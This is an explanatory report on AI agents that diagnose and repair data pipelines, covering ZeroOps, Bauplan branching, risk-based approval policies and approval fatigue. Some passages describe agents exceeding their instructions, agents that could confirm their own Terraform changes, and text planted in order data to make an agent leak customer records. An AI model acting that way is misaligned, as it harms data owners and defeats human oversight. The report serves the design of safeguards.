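# Data pipelines run and repaired by AI agents without human review: oversight and audit

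## How a data pipeline works and what an agent can do to it

A data pipeline is a chain of scheduled jobs that collects data, transforms it and delivers it to reports, applications or models. A shop may use one to turn yesterday's orders into this morning's sales figures, or a bank to prepare the figures it must report to its regulator. Data engineers write these jobs and fix them when they break, often at night. Since about 2025, the large data and cloud companies have offered AI agents to do both. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, in a loop, until it judges the task done. Its tools may let it read logs, query databases, edit code, or create and delete servers.

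An unattended repair is a change that an agent makes to a failed pipeline or its infrastructure and puts into use before a person has reviewed it. Such a repair can have the morning's figures ready on time without waking anyone, but people must work out afterwards what the agent changed and whether the change was right. How well they can do that depends on the agent's limits and the records the system kept.

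### From an order to a dashboard

For example, an online shop's ordering system might keep a table called `orders`, with one row per order and columns for the order number, customer number, date, status and amount. The manager wants a dashboard, a page of charts, showing each day's revenue. Heavy queries on the ordering system would slow it down for customers, so at two each morning a job copies the previous day's orders into a warehouse, a separate database for analysis. Engineers call this step ingestion. A transformation job, usually written in the query language SQL, then removes duplicates and cancelled orders, adds up the remaining amounts and writes the total as one row in a table called `daily_revenue`, which the dashboard reads. Many teams call the raw copy bronze, the cleaned version silver and the finished table gold.

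Between steps, the pipeline runs data tests, which are automatic checks on a table, for example that no order number occurs twice, that every order has a customer number, or that no amount is negative. When a test fails, the pipeline can stop, so that the manager sees old figures instead of wrong ones. But tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. If the shop switches from recording amounts in euros to recording them in cents, all three tests still pass and revenue appears to rise a hundredfold. The manager would notice a jump that large but might miss a smaller one. A silent error is wrong data or a wrong repair that raises no alarm because the job finishes and the tests pass.

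A scheduler, or orchestrator, such as the open-source program Airflow starts each job once the previous one has finished, retries failures and sends alerts. After correcting a job, engineers often have to rerun it for past days, a process called a backfill. To find out what else needs rerunning, they check the lineage, a record of which tables and jobs feed each table and which depend on it. In the shop, the lineage runs from `orders` through the raw copy and `daily_revenue` to the dashboard. In a large company, it can include thousands of tables that no single person has ever looked at together.

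All of this happens in production, the live systems and data that users depend on. A careful engineer first tests a change on a copy of these systems and data, then submits it as a pull request, a proposed edit to shared code that colleagues can read before it takes effect. The pull request is an approval gate, a point where a change waits until a person or a fixed rule allows it.

### The infrastructure beneath

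The shop's jobs need a data warehouse, file storage, a machine for the scheduler, network rules and passwords. The team can set these up by hand on a cloud provider's website or describe them in text files, an approach called infrastructure as code. A tool then creates, changes or deletes the real resources until they match the description. HashiCorp's Terraform is among the most widely used of these tools. An agent can write Terraform files much as it writes SQL, and it can also run Terraform if it has a command line and cloud credentials.

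The command `terraform plan` compares the files with what exists and lists everything Terraform would create, change or delete, without changing anything. `terraform apply` makes those changes. By default it prints the list again and waits for someone to type "yes", but the `-auto-approve` option skips the confirmation. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource that Terraform manages in that project, after asking for similar confirmation. A team can also save a plan to a file, have a colleague read it, and then apply exactly that plan. The typed "yes" is a much weaker safeguard than this review, because an agent that runs the command can also type the word.

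Terraform relies on a state file to track which real resources it manages. The state file links each name in the team's files, say `warehouse`, to the identifier of one particular database at the cloud provider. Much can go wrong even when the team's files contain no errors. If the state file is missing, perhaps because it sits on an engineer's old laptop, Terraform treats the running resources as nonexistent, and its plan lists them all to be created again. If someone replaces the state file with another project's, running `terraform destroy` deletes that project's resources. If an engineer removes the warehouse from the team's files while the state file still lists it, the next plan includes deleting the warehouse.

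Some edits that look harmless also delete resources. Providers don't allow certain settings to change after a resource is created, so when an edit changes one, Terraform deletes the resource and builds a new one. Replacing the scheduler's machine may take a few minutes. Replacing a database loses its contents unless there is a backup. The text files describe the database's name and size but not its rows, so running `terraform apply` again produces an empty database.

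Engineers limit such damage through least privilege, which means giving an agent or person only the access needed for the task. An agent that fixes the shop's revenue calculation needs to read the raw orders and write to a test copy of `daily_revenue`, but it does not need credentials that can delete the warehouse.

### Six ways to fail

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) sorts pipeline failures into six classes. Most of the team work at the firm ishango.ai. The paper proposes a design based on vendors' documentation and earlier research, and reports no measurements from a working deployment. The classes are still useful because each calls for different evidence and a different remedy. The table pairs some of the paper's examples with what might happen in the shop.

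| Class | Examples in Eshun and colleagues | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Missing values, duplicates, values out of range | A fault at the till sends each order twice |
| Schema change | Someone renames, retypes, drops or adds a column | `customer_id` becomes `cust_id` |
| Upstream source change | New interface version, moved files, revoked credentials, new meaning for a field | The amount now includes sales tax |
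| Infrastructure | Full disks, exhausted memory, expired certificates | The warehouse runs out of space on a holiday weekend |
| Orchestration | Deadlocks, wrong schedules, floods of retries | The revenue job starts before the orders arrive |
| Model workflow | Training that diverges, predictions that drift | A sales forecast gets worse month by month |

A full disk stops the job and an engineer gets an alert within minutes, but a change in a field's meaning may not stop any job or trigger an alert. Even when an alert comes, the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause, as Eshun and colleagues point out, so whoever investigates has to trace the data's lineage back. An agent that reads only the last job's error message is likely to fix the wrong job.

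### The repair loop, run on a renamed column

In the design of Eshun and colleagues, a repair passes through a closed loop of eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, remediate, verify and learn. People have traditionally carried out all eight, using scripts for the mechanical parts. Eshun and colleagues assign most of the stages to a mixture of fixed rules and language-model agents. In one of their worked cases, which could happen to the shop on any night, the developers of a source system rename the column `customer_id` to `cust_id` without telling anyone.

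A monitor or test first has to detect the problem. Here, a check on the incoming columns fails at ingestion. Triage means deciding which alerts belong together, what kind of failure they point to and how urgent it is. The triage agent classifies this failure as a schema change and uses the lineage to find fourteen downstream tables and two dashboards at risk. To diagnose the cause, a separate agent compares the columns with those of the last successful run, identifies the rename and retrieves a similar incident from four months earlier.

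The planning agent may choose only from a library of remedies the team has already approved. It selects the one for renamed columns, which generates a pull request to map the new name to the old and a notice to the source's owners that they have broken the agreed format. If nothing in the library had fit, the agent would have been allowed only to pass the incident to a person with a summary of the investigation.

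The patch then reaches the approval gate, where a written policy sets whether a person must confirm an action, based on its risk. One engineer confirms this patch. In the remediation stage, the system runs the code's own automatic tests, applies the patch and backfills the affected day. A verification agent repeats the check that originally failed and confirms that the downstream tables are up to date. Finally, the system stores a record of the whole episode for use in later diagnoses. The record shows whether a person or only an automatic check confirmed the outcome, so that later diagnoses do not give a lucky recovery the same weight as a reviewed one.

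The weak point in this sequence is the inference that the name that vanished and the name that appeared refer to the same column. Comparing column names cannot establish that. Suppose the shop had replaced customer numbers with household numbers and called the new column `cust_id`. The comparison would look identical, the same patch would pass the same check, and every customer count would be wrong from that night on. Someone would have to compare the values in the old and new columns or ask the developers. Eshun and colleagues warn more generally that a language model will produce a fluent account of a failure's cause whether or not the evidence supports it. Their design requires the diagnosing agent to cite its evidence, which helps approvers who read it.

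A wrong repair can also trigger new alerts, which the loop treats as new incidents and responds to with further repairs on top of the mistaken one. The paper proposes capping the number of automatic actions per pipeline per day and preferring changes that allow a rollback, which returns code, data or infrastructure to its state before the change.

Many failures can be repaired without a language model. In another of the paper's cases, a cloud provider reclaims a machine while a job is waiting on it, and the job hangs. The agent finds three identical incidents in the history, each of which ended when someone restarted the job, so it does the same. The engineer reads a message about it later. The repair is fully unattended and fairly safe, provided that running the job twice does no harm. Eshun and colleagues suggest that after enough repetitions a team should turn such a repair into a fixed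 rule that runs without the model.

### Where the agent sits

How much damage an agent can do and when a person can check its work depend heavily on whether the agent works on the pipeline before release, proposes repairs in production, or applies those repairs itself.

*Agentic Data Operations Platform (ADOP)*, reprinted by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, describes a design from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that keeps the agent out of production. An engineer describes a new data source in ordinary language, and a coordinating agent starts other agents that write the transformation code, data tests and schedule. Engineers review the result, and an automatic release process moves the approved files into production. By default, the code that runs there each night is fixed and calls no model. The agents receive no passwords and work mostly from column descriptions and statistics instead of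 the raw records. AWS still tells its customers to treat the output as a draft because it may contain subtle errors, for example in a generated rule for masking personal data.

This arrangement appeals to auditors because the code that produced Tuesday's figure is on file and will produce the same figure again from the same input. But when the shop renames its column at two in the morning, no agent is on hand to repair the job. It fails and waits for an engineer, who may use an agent in development to write the patch. Any mistake that slips through review recurs every night.

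Other products place the agent in production but only let it propose repairs. In Databricks' Genie ZeroOps, for example, the agent watches live jobs, investigates failures and drafts repairs, which a person accepts or rejects. The safety of this arrangement depends on how carefully that person reviews the repairs. Eshun and colleagues note that when an agent is usually right, people start approving its work without checking it. They recommend that people regularly sample and re-examine the agent's diagnoses.

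An agent that applies its own repairs removes the wait. AWS publishes instructions for building a pipeline in which an agent uses knowledge of the business to correct bad records and writes the corrections back to the company's data store. The agent can also open a pull request to stop the error from recurring. A repair agent from dltHub, a company that makes data-loading software, likewise commits its own repairs. Changes to records can be harder to review than changes to code, because a record's old value is lost unless somebody arranged to keep it, while the code's history normally preserves earlier versions.

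A team can move the same agent between these placements by changing its settings. A team that starts by having the agent propose changes may turn on automatic approval for restarts, then for column mappings, and after a year have a system very different from the one it first assessed.

### How far practice had gone by late 2026

Most evidence on adoption comes from companies that sell the agents. Google's evidence is in *Exploring The Data Engineering Agent* (Bezold and Chandra, 2025), a post by two of the product's managers that Google updated when the agent became generally available on 22 April 2026. The agent builds pipelines in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, from plain-language requests. In one example, which closely resembles the shop's pipeline, it loads customer orders, standardises the dates, removes duplicates and writes a clean table. When a pipeline fails, a user can ask the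 agent to read the logs, identify the cause and suggest a fix. In the functions the post describes, a person starts the investigation and approves changes to existing pipelines, so the product is one of the agents that propose, although the post advertises "truly autonomous data engineering operations".

The post also quotes the telecoms company Vodafone as saying the agent moved the company's transformation scripts to Google's system with no manual intervention and cut the usual migration time by 90%. A migration is easier to check than a repair because the new pipeline's output can be compared with the old pipeline's.

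Carl Perry of Snowflake, a rival warehouse company, sets out five stages on the way to autonomous data engineering in *More than an AI copilot* (Perry, 2026). He argues that AI tools have become very good at writing code and debugging failures but have also multiplied the amount there is to manage. If he is right, companies that use agents to build pipelines will soon have more pipelines than their engineers can watch, and a strong reason to let agents repair them too. Snowflake's product pages advertise "autonomous pipelines" alongside CoCo, a coding agent that the company says can migrate pipelines and automate transformation work from a single prompt. In June 2026, Snowflake added a desktop application, cloud-based agents, and a kit for building further agents (Snowflake, 2026).

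HKU SPACE's *From weeks to minutes* includes AWS's account of its work for Formula 1, where a team member uploads a document describing a new data source. Agents then produce the transformations, the data-protection classification and the infrastructure code for a complete pipeline.

Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents created 80% of new databases on Neon in October 2025, up from 0.1% in October 2023. Neon is a database service that Databricks agreed to buy in May 2025. The agents' share of new branches, which are isolated working copies of a database, rose from 0.1% to 97%. Most of the growth in the database share seems to have come before the purchase was announced, since Gilbane's *Databricks to acquire Neon* (2025), which relays the announcement, already puts that share at over 80%.

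The Databricks report's list of key findings shortens this to "80% of databases are built by AI agents", which is far too broad. The measurement covers one service, which starts a new database in half a second and suits agents that write applications from a prompt. It counts databases created, so an agent that makes and discards thirty test databases in an afternoon counts for more than a company that has run one for ten years. The figure does show that agents now routinely create infrastructure, at volumes nobody could review item by item. By June 2026, Databricks (2026) reported 12 million database launches a day, by all users, on the product it built from Neon's technology.

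The same *State of AI Agents* report cites a survey in which only 19% of organisations had deployed agents, mostly to a limited extent. Eshun and colleagues used public documentation to compare how far eight commercial products automated repair as of mid-2026. They found the fullest automation in Databricks and ServiceNow, whose platforms already contain the catalogue, scheduling or workflow system that a repair involves. Monte Carlo, which specialises in data monitoring, left repairs largely to people, and IBM's Databand only detected and diagnosed problems.

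### Why a wrong table can go unnoticed for weeks

Ordinary software has silent errors too, but many of its failures are obvious to users. If the shop's checkout page breaks, customers complain within the hour, whereas a wrong revenue figure looks just like a correct one to the person reading it.

Suppose the shop's developers replace the column `amount` with `amount_net` and `amount_gross`, which hold the amounts before and after 20% sales tax. The revenue job fails. An agent maps the old name to `amount_gross`, the job runs, no value is missing or negative, and the dashboard is ready by seven. True revenue is €10,000 a day, but the table now shows €12,000. The manager sees the higher figure and orders more stock. A comparison with card payments would seem to confirm the new figure, because card payments include the tax. The accountant finds the discrepancy three weeks later while preparing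 the tax return. By then, 21 rows are wrong and the total is €42,000 too high.

Rolling back the agent's patch takes a minute but doesn't correct any of those rows. Someone has to backfill all 21 days, which is possible only if the raw orders still exist. They then have to follow the lineage to every table, forecast and report that used the wrong figures. None of this reverses the stock order. Eshun and colleagues, citing research by Nithya Sambasivan and others on data work in AI, say that faults of this kind are common and compound silently.

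The accountant's discovery also means that someone has to search three weeks of changes, from the last correct row to the day of the tax return, for the one that caused the error. No engineer remembers that change, because the agent made it. The search therefore depends on whether the system kept an audit record, a stored account of the agent's action that is complete and protected enough for someone else to reconstruct and judge the action later.

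## Databricks Genie ZeroOps: the agent proposes a repair and a person approves it

Databricks runs a cloud platform where companies store tables, schedule pipelines and train models. In June 2026 it announced Genie ZeroOps, whose agent drafts repairs but makes none without a person's approval. The system's safety depends on how well the agent tests each repair and how carefully the person reviews it.

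### Four steps from alert to pull request

*Introducing Genie ZeroOps* (Aslam, Kats and colleagues) divides the agent's work into detecting, assessing, remediating and verifying, a shorter version of the eight-stage repair loop. For example, the online shop might open a second branch whose orders arrive in a separate file that the ingestion job doesn't read. The job would still finish on time every night, but a fifth of the orders would be missing.

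No job has failed when such a problem occurs, so the agent detects it by monitoring data quality as well as logs and run histories. It then assesses the problem by following the lineage in Unity Catalog, Databricks' register of tables and permissions. It searches upstream for the cause, which might be a bug, a schema change three tables away or bad data from another pipeline, and downstream for the affected tables and dashboards. In *Genie ZeroOps*, a demonstration recorded at Databricks' June conference, the agent traces a similar silent drop in data to a single table.

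The agent then writes code to fix the fault, using the team's pull requests and work tickets as background. In the shop, it might find the reason for the second file in a ticket about the new branch. It tests the repair in a sandbox, an environment cut off from production. The incident appears in an inbox sorted by severity, with the agent's account of the cause, the affected tables, the proposed repair and whether it passed its test. The repair takes the form of a pull request.

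For a machine-learning model, such as the shop's sales forecast, the agent trains a replacement on corrected inputs and evaluates it by the same criteria as the current model. It proposes the replacement only if it performs measurably better, and the team can shift live traffic to it gradually.

Few companies can have used ZeroOps yet. Enterprise AI World's *Databricks Expands Genie Product Suite to Empower Teams to Build Reusable Agents* reported at the launch that Genie Code, Databricks' coding agent, was generally available, while ZeroOps would soon enter private preview, a trial open only to customers Databricks admits. In late November 2026, the announcement by Aslam and colleagues still listed ZeroOps as "coming soon", with early access on request. It therefore appears that ZeroOps had not been generally released by early December. The preview covers jobs, pipelines, tables and machine-learning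 workloads, and Databricks plans to support apps and operational databases later.

### How a repair can run on real data without changing it

ZeroOps tests a repair on a shallow clone, which copies a table's metadata without duplicating the underlying data. The usual alternatives all have drawbacks. Invented data rarely contains the oddity that broke the job, a full copy of a large table takes time and storage, and a test on the production table may damage it.

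This works because a table on such a platform consists of data files and a list of the files that make up its current version. A shallow clone copies only the list. If the shop's raw orders fill 2,000 files, the clone is ready almost at once and points to those same files. When the repair changes rows in three of them, the platform writes three new files and lists them in the clone in place of the old ones. The production table still lists the original files, so the dashboard shows the same figures as before, and the experiment can be discarded by deleting the clone.

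According to Databricks' *Agentic Data Engineering with Genie Code and Genie ZeroOps*, the agent makes a shallow copy only when a test has to write something. Otherwise it uses read-only checks and dry runs, which go through a job's steps without making its changes. The sandbox blocks direct writes to production.

A clone protects only tables, and many jobs do more than write tables. The shop's revenue job might finish by emailing a restocking order to a supplier. Running it on a clone would leave the production tables alone but still send a real order. Network isolation prevents this by stopping the sandbox from contacting outside systems. It also limits the harm if somebody plants text in an order's comment field telling the agent to send customer records elsewhere. Scoped permissions restrict which data and functions the sandbox can use, so that a test of the revenue job cannot read the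 payroll. Databricks adds that ZeroOps can reach only data that the user's own credentials allow, though that rule alone restricts very little when the user is an administrator with access to everything.

Isolation also limits what a test can establish. If a job failed because a currency service changed its interface, an isolated sandbox cannot call the service to test the new code. The test can cover only the rest of the job, perhaps with a saved or invented reply in place of a live one. Even a test on real data can miss a repair that misinterprets a column. The mistaken repair that mapped the shop's old `amount` column to amounts including tax would have run without errors on a shallow clone.

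### What can change between the test and the approval

Aslam and colleagues write of the sandbox: "What was tested is exactly what gets applied." This can be true of the code, since the pull request can contain the same lines that the agent ran. But the result also depends on the data those lines read and the code around them, and both can change while the repair waits in the inbox. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

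New data is the most common cause. For example, the shop's revenue job might fail at two on Saturday morning because amounts have started to arrive as text, such as "12.50". Within half an hour, the agent has written a repair that converts the text to numbers and tested it on a clone. An engineer approves it on Monday at nine. By then two more batches have arrived, and Monday's includes the first orders from a French branch, which writes amounts as "12,50". Depending on how the repair handles the comma, the job fails again, drops the amounts or reads them as 1,250. The test didn't cover these outcomes because the French orders didn't exist when it ran.

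Two repairs that are each correct alone can cause a new error together. For example, when the shop switches from euros to cents, €10,000 of daily revenue appears as €1,000,000. This triggers one alert about the cleaned orders and another about `daily_revenue`. If the agent treats them as separate incidents, it may add a division by 100 to both the cleaning job and the revenue job. Each repair restores the figure to €10,000 in its own sandbox, but once an engineer has approved both, the dashboard shows €100. The code-sharing system reports no conflict because it checks for edits to the same lines, and these repairs are in different files.

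ZeroOps traces failures through the lineage, which should help it recognise a shared cause, but this doesn't help when the competing repair comes from elsewhere. For example, the shop's developers might notice their mistake and switch back to euros at eight on Monday, an hour before the engineer approves the agent's proposed division.

Terraform has a partial safeguard against this kind of problem: it rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since someone made the plan. A data platform could similarly record which version of each table the agent tested against, and cancel an approval if any of those tables has changed. In a pipeline that receives data every few minutes, this rule would cancel nearly every approval. Rerunning the test on a fresh clone immediately after the approval, with all other approved repairs included, would be more practical there. Aslam and colleagues describe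 no second test. Bauplan, another data platform, narrows the gap by letting an agent repair a branch of the data and then publishing that branch.

### The most autonomous products are tied to one vendor

ZeroOps can clone a table, trace its lineage and rerun its job because Databricks controls the storage, the catalogue and the scheduler. If the shop schedules its jobs with Airflow and keeps its orders in another company's database, the agent cannot reach either system. Eshun and colleagues compared eight platforms, including Acceldata, Dynatrace, Datadog and PagerDuty. They found that the two with the most complete automated repair, Databricks and ServiceNow, were also the most tied to a single vendor.

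The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Eshun and colleagues rated the products by their own judgement and scored ZeroOps from its launch announcement. They gave it the top mark for automated repair even though a person must approve everything it does. PagerDuty, which manages incidents, fits the pattern less well. They rated it "good" for both automated repair and independence from any vendor, but it has no built-in way to represent tables or data quality. The paper also proposes a vendor-neutral alternative, so the finding helps its case.

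Because of this dependence, one company can supply the agent, the sandbox where its repairs are tested, the page where the approver reads the results, and the log of the agent's actions. An approver who wants an independent check has to use a source outside the platform, for instance by comparing the repaired revenue figures with the shop's bank statement.

### Approval of every repair or approval by risk

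Under ZeroOps, a person must approve both restarting a stalled job and rewriting a revenue calculation. This rule is easy to state and audit. But if a job fails at two in the morning, the dashboard can stay out of date until someone wakes up, even when a restart would fix the problem.

The design by Eshun and colleagues sorts actions by risk instead. Their example policy, a short file that the team keeps under version control, covers four actions.

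| Action | Risk | Who decides | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry a task | Low | The system, automatically | At most five a day per pipeline |
| Backfill part of a table, such as one day | Medium | One person, in a chat program | Confidence in the diagnosis of at least 0.8 |
| Roll back a release | Medium | One person | The rollback is a pull request that reverses the earlier change |
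| Change a table's schema | High | A person, never automatic | The agent only recommends, and a person makes the change through a pull request |

The system runs a backfill once a person approves it, but a person both approves and carries out a schema change. Carrying it out takes longer and makes it harder to agree to the change without understanding it. Eshun and colleagues also put production releases and anything that deletes data in the high-risk class, where they would often limit the agent to recommendations.

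A team with 40 incidents a week, 30 of them fixed by a retry, would make 40 decisions under the Databricks rule and ten under this policy. That reduction depends on classifying actions correctly, but the policy classifies them by type, whatever the pipeline. A retry is harmless if the job overwrites yesterday's total, but if the job emails an order to a supplier before it fails, five automatic retries could send five more orders. A backfill of an abandoned test table needs the same approval as a backfill of figures for a regulator. A team adopting the policy would need someone who knows which pipelines require exceptions and can add them.

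The confidence threshold is useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that diagnoses scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Eshun and colleagues say the agents should report calibrated confidence, but they give no measurements of it. A small demonstration program accompanies the paper, but the policy as a whole is also untested, and nobody has shown that its limit of five retries is better than a lower or higher one.

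### Why a lucky recovery should not become a precedent

A system that diagnoses new incidents by retrieving old ones can repeat its own wrong diagnoses. Say that the shop's revenue job fails because a supplier's server is down. The agent restarts the job, and the server happens to come back a minute later. The job succeeds, the checks pass, and the system records that a restart fixed the failure. A month later, the supplier revokes the shop's password, which produces a similar error message. The agent finds the old incident and restarts the job again, which only delays the real repair.

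This is why the repair records in the design by Eshun and colleagues show who or what confirmed each outcome. The tag "auto-verified" means that the original checks passed and kept passing through a waiting period, while "human-confirmed" means that a person reviewed the outcome. The tag matters more when a team turns a repeated repair into a fixed rule. The paper's criterion is that the same diagnosis and remedy recur across several episodes. Three restarts that worked by chance would meet this criterion unless the team also required a person to have confirmed some of them.

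The tag is only as reliable as the engineer's review. If an engineer rushes through twenty incidents before a meeting and clicks "confirm" on each, the system will store all twenty as precedents at the higher level of trust.

### How closely people look at what they approve

The best recent figures on how often people approve an agent's requests come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

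Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the response. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

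Anthropic ran the same commands past a classifier, a separate model that checks whether an action is safe and within what the user asked for. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only to 943.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose. Engineers responsible for a company's revenue table might check more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission prompts with the classifier, a change it made the default for most subscribers that month. Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using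 the classifier. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People also remove approval gates that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

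The usual reply is that people give more attention to fewer, better prepared decisions. A developer may see hundreds of Claude Code prompts in a day, each about one command in the middle of a task, while a ZeroOps approver sees a whole repair, with the cause of the failure, the repair's likely effects and a test result. Anthropic's data partly supports this reply. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, thirteen times the rate for single commands. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something. The figure shows that people engage with plans, but Anthropic's experiment did not test whether they notice the dangerous ones.

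Approvers can also become less careful when the agent prepares the decision well. Databricks marks repairs that have passed the sandbox test and advertises a "one-click pull request". An engineer who has seen that mark on fifty good repairs has little reason to open the fifty-first, and a wrong repair of the shop's tax column would carry the same mark. To catch the error, the approver would need evidence that the agent hadn't gathered, such as the definition of the new column. A company could test its approvers by occasionally placing a known bad repair in the inbox, blocking its release, and counting how many people reject it.

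The number of decisions may not stay small either. In November 2026, Databricks (2026) announced a new version of Genie, its general assistant, which works on long tasks on its own and sends people decisions through a priority inbox and email. Staff who use several such agents could receive as many requests as the developers in Anthropic's data.

Databricks and Anthropic now leave most small approvals to software. According to *Genie Code*, Databricks' documentation for the agent underlying ZeroOps, an AI classifier approves individual actions by default, though users can choose to approve each one themselves. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure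 themselves.

Databricks' customers can already have an agent make repairs without going through the inbox. Since 27 August 2026, Databricks (2026) has offered a trial feature that runs Genie Code as a step in a scheduled job. Genie Code follows a written instruction autonomously and can call tools. A team could instruct it to repair a table whenever the previous step fails. If its credentials allowed it to write to that table, the repair could reach production before anyone saw it.

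## Bauplan: the agent repairs a branch of the data and a check tests the result

Software developers usually change a program on a branch, a separate line of versions, and merge it into the main version once the change works. Bauplan, a data company in New York, applies this method to tables. An agent can write anything to a branch of the shop's data, and the dashboard keeps showing the production tables until a person or a program merges the branch.

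Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, argue that companies should solve this isolation problem before they let agents work on production data. Tagliabue and Greco work at Bauplan. The paper, first released in November 2025, describes a working example but does not measure how often repairs succeed.

### All of the tables or none

Bauplan is a lakehouse, a platform that keeps its tables as files in cloud storage. Most lakehouses can ensure that a change to one table is published either completely or not at all, but pipelines usually change several tables. If the shop's nightly run writes the cleaned orders and then fails before it reaches `daily_revenue`, each table is valid on its own, but the dashboard combines today's orders with yesterday's revenue.

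After every write, Bauplan stores a commit, a record of which version each table in the lakehouse had at that moment. A branch is a label that points to a commit. Like the shallow clones in ZeroOps, a branch copies no data and keeps new writes out of production, but it covers every table at once. A merge updates the production catalogue in a single step, so readers see all of the new tables or none of them. The old commits remain, and engineers can use them to restore even a table that an agent has deleted, according to *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

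Ordinary scheduled runs work the same way. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform opens a temporary branch, writes the run's tables there and runs the data tests on them. If the code and the tests succeed, the platform merges the branch automatically. If either fails, production stays unchanged. The platform keeps the failed branch for inspection, according to Bauplan's *Transactional pipelines*.

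Branches protect the tables, and sandboxed execution limits what else the agent's code can reach. Each transformation runs in its own container, receives tables and returns a table. The platform reads and writes the data, so the code never needs storage credentials. A company can list the software packages it allows, and Tagliabue and colleagues write that the transformations have no internet access. Older documentation from Bauplan lists an `internet_access` option for transformations that need it, so a team relying on this isolation should check its own settings.

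### The self-repairing pipeline

In Tagliabue and colleagues' example, a pipeline run fails and an engineer asks an agent to repair it. The engineer also writes a verifier, a program that checks the conditions a correct result must meet. The agent reads logs, queries tables, edits the pipeline's code and runs it on a branch, repeating these steps until it has an answer. It then submits a branch of the data, and the platform runs the verifier on it. If the branch passes, an engineer reviews the result and supervises the merge.

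Tagliabue and Greco (2025) had published a prototype a month earlier in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*. They built a small pipeline on New York taxi data and deliberately broke it with incompatible versions of NumPy and pandas, two common Python packages. In a sample run, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved the logs, created debugging branches, changed the declared software environment and ran the code again. Other models, including GPT-5-mini, failed but did not damage the lakehouse. Tagliabue and Greco report large differences between models but give no success rates.

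The fault they chose is fairly easy to check. It crashes the job, so everyone knows something is wrong, and the repair changes package versions but not the meaning of any column. The shop's confusion over amounts with and without tax would be a much harder test.

### Two agents repair related tables on the same night

Suppose a fault at the till sends every order twice, with a new order number each time, so the usual removal of duplicates misses the copies. The shop had 400 orders worth €10,000, but its cleaned table, `orders_clean`, holds 800 rows worth €20,000. Two tables draw on it, `daily_revenue` and `daily_orders`, which counts the orders. The dashboard divides revenue by the count to show the average order value, which should be €25. A finance agent looks after the revenue table, a sales agent looks after the count, and both receive alerts.

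Without branches, the finance agent edits production directly. It removes the duplicates from `orders_clean`, but its job crashes before rebuilding `daily_revenue`. A minute later the sales agent reads `orders_clean`, finds 400 orders and updates the count. The dashboard now divides €20,000 by 400 and shows an average order of €50. The finance agent then decides that its method was wrong, puts the duplicates back and starts again. Anyone who investigates now finds 800 orders in one table and a count of 400 in the other.

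With branches, each agent works from its own view of production as it was at two o'clock. The crash happens on the finance agent's branch, where the sales agent cannot see it. Production still shows €20,000 and 800 orders, which are both wrong but consistent with each other. The finance agent's second attempt works, and an engineer merges `orders_clean` and `daily_revenue` into production together.

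If the sales agent has also rewritten `orders_clean`, its merge may now fail. According to Bauplan's *Conflict Management*, the platform rejects a merge when two branches have independently created the same table, and conflicts can arise when other pipelines write to a table under repair. If the merge fails, the sales agent would have to start again from the new version of production.

But the sales agent may have left `orders_clean` alone and changed the counting job to halve its result. On its branch, 800 rows give the correct count of 400. The two branches changed different tables, so Bauplan reports no conflict, and every figure on the morning's dashboard is right. The next night, the counting job halves the count from a table that no longer contains duplicates. If the shop again receives 400 orders worth €10,000 in total, the dashboard shows 200 orders and an average order value of €50.

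Whether anyone catches this earlier depends on what the team publishes. Bauplan's *Branching workflows* recommends two methods. The team can merge the tables themselves, so that production receives exactly the data that passed the tests, though the inputs may be hours old by then. Or it can merge only the code, then rerun the pipeline and the tests on the latest production data, which takes twice the computing. In the shop, the second method would produce the count of 200 that same night, and a test requiring between 300 and 500 orders would stop it.

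Sheng and colleagues report in *GitLake* that Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and that only about ten merge attempts in 100,000 end in a conflict. The figure includes only conflicts that the platform detects, so it would not include the halved count. It would also exclude a second case in Bauplan's documentation, in which a pipeline branches off after another has merged, writes a table with the same name and silently replaces the first pipeline's work.

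In *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, Sheng and colleagues also found a gap in the all-or-nothing rule by modelling the system in Alloy, a program that searches for sequences of steps that break a rule. If a run fails after writing its first table, its branch stays open. An agent can then start a new branch from it, do other work there and merge the new branch into production, which also publishes the failed run's table. Hiding failed branches would prevent this, but it would also stop an agent from resuming a long run from where it failed. The later *GitLake* paper leaves the problem to future work.

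### If nobody reviews the merge

Whether a person has to review a repair depends on whether the agent may merge into production. Tagliabue and Greco point out that a company can deny agents this permission, in which case somebody else must do the merge. An agent that has the permission can merge a repair once it passes the verifier. Companies will probably face growing pressure to grant it, because creating a branch takes few resources while reviewing one takes a person's time. Sheng and colleagues predict in *GitLake* that "verification will soon be the bottleneck".

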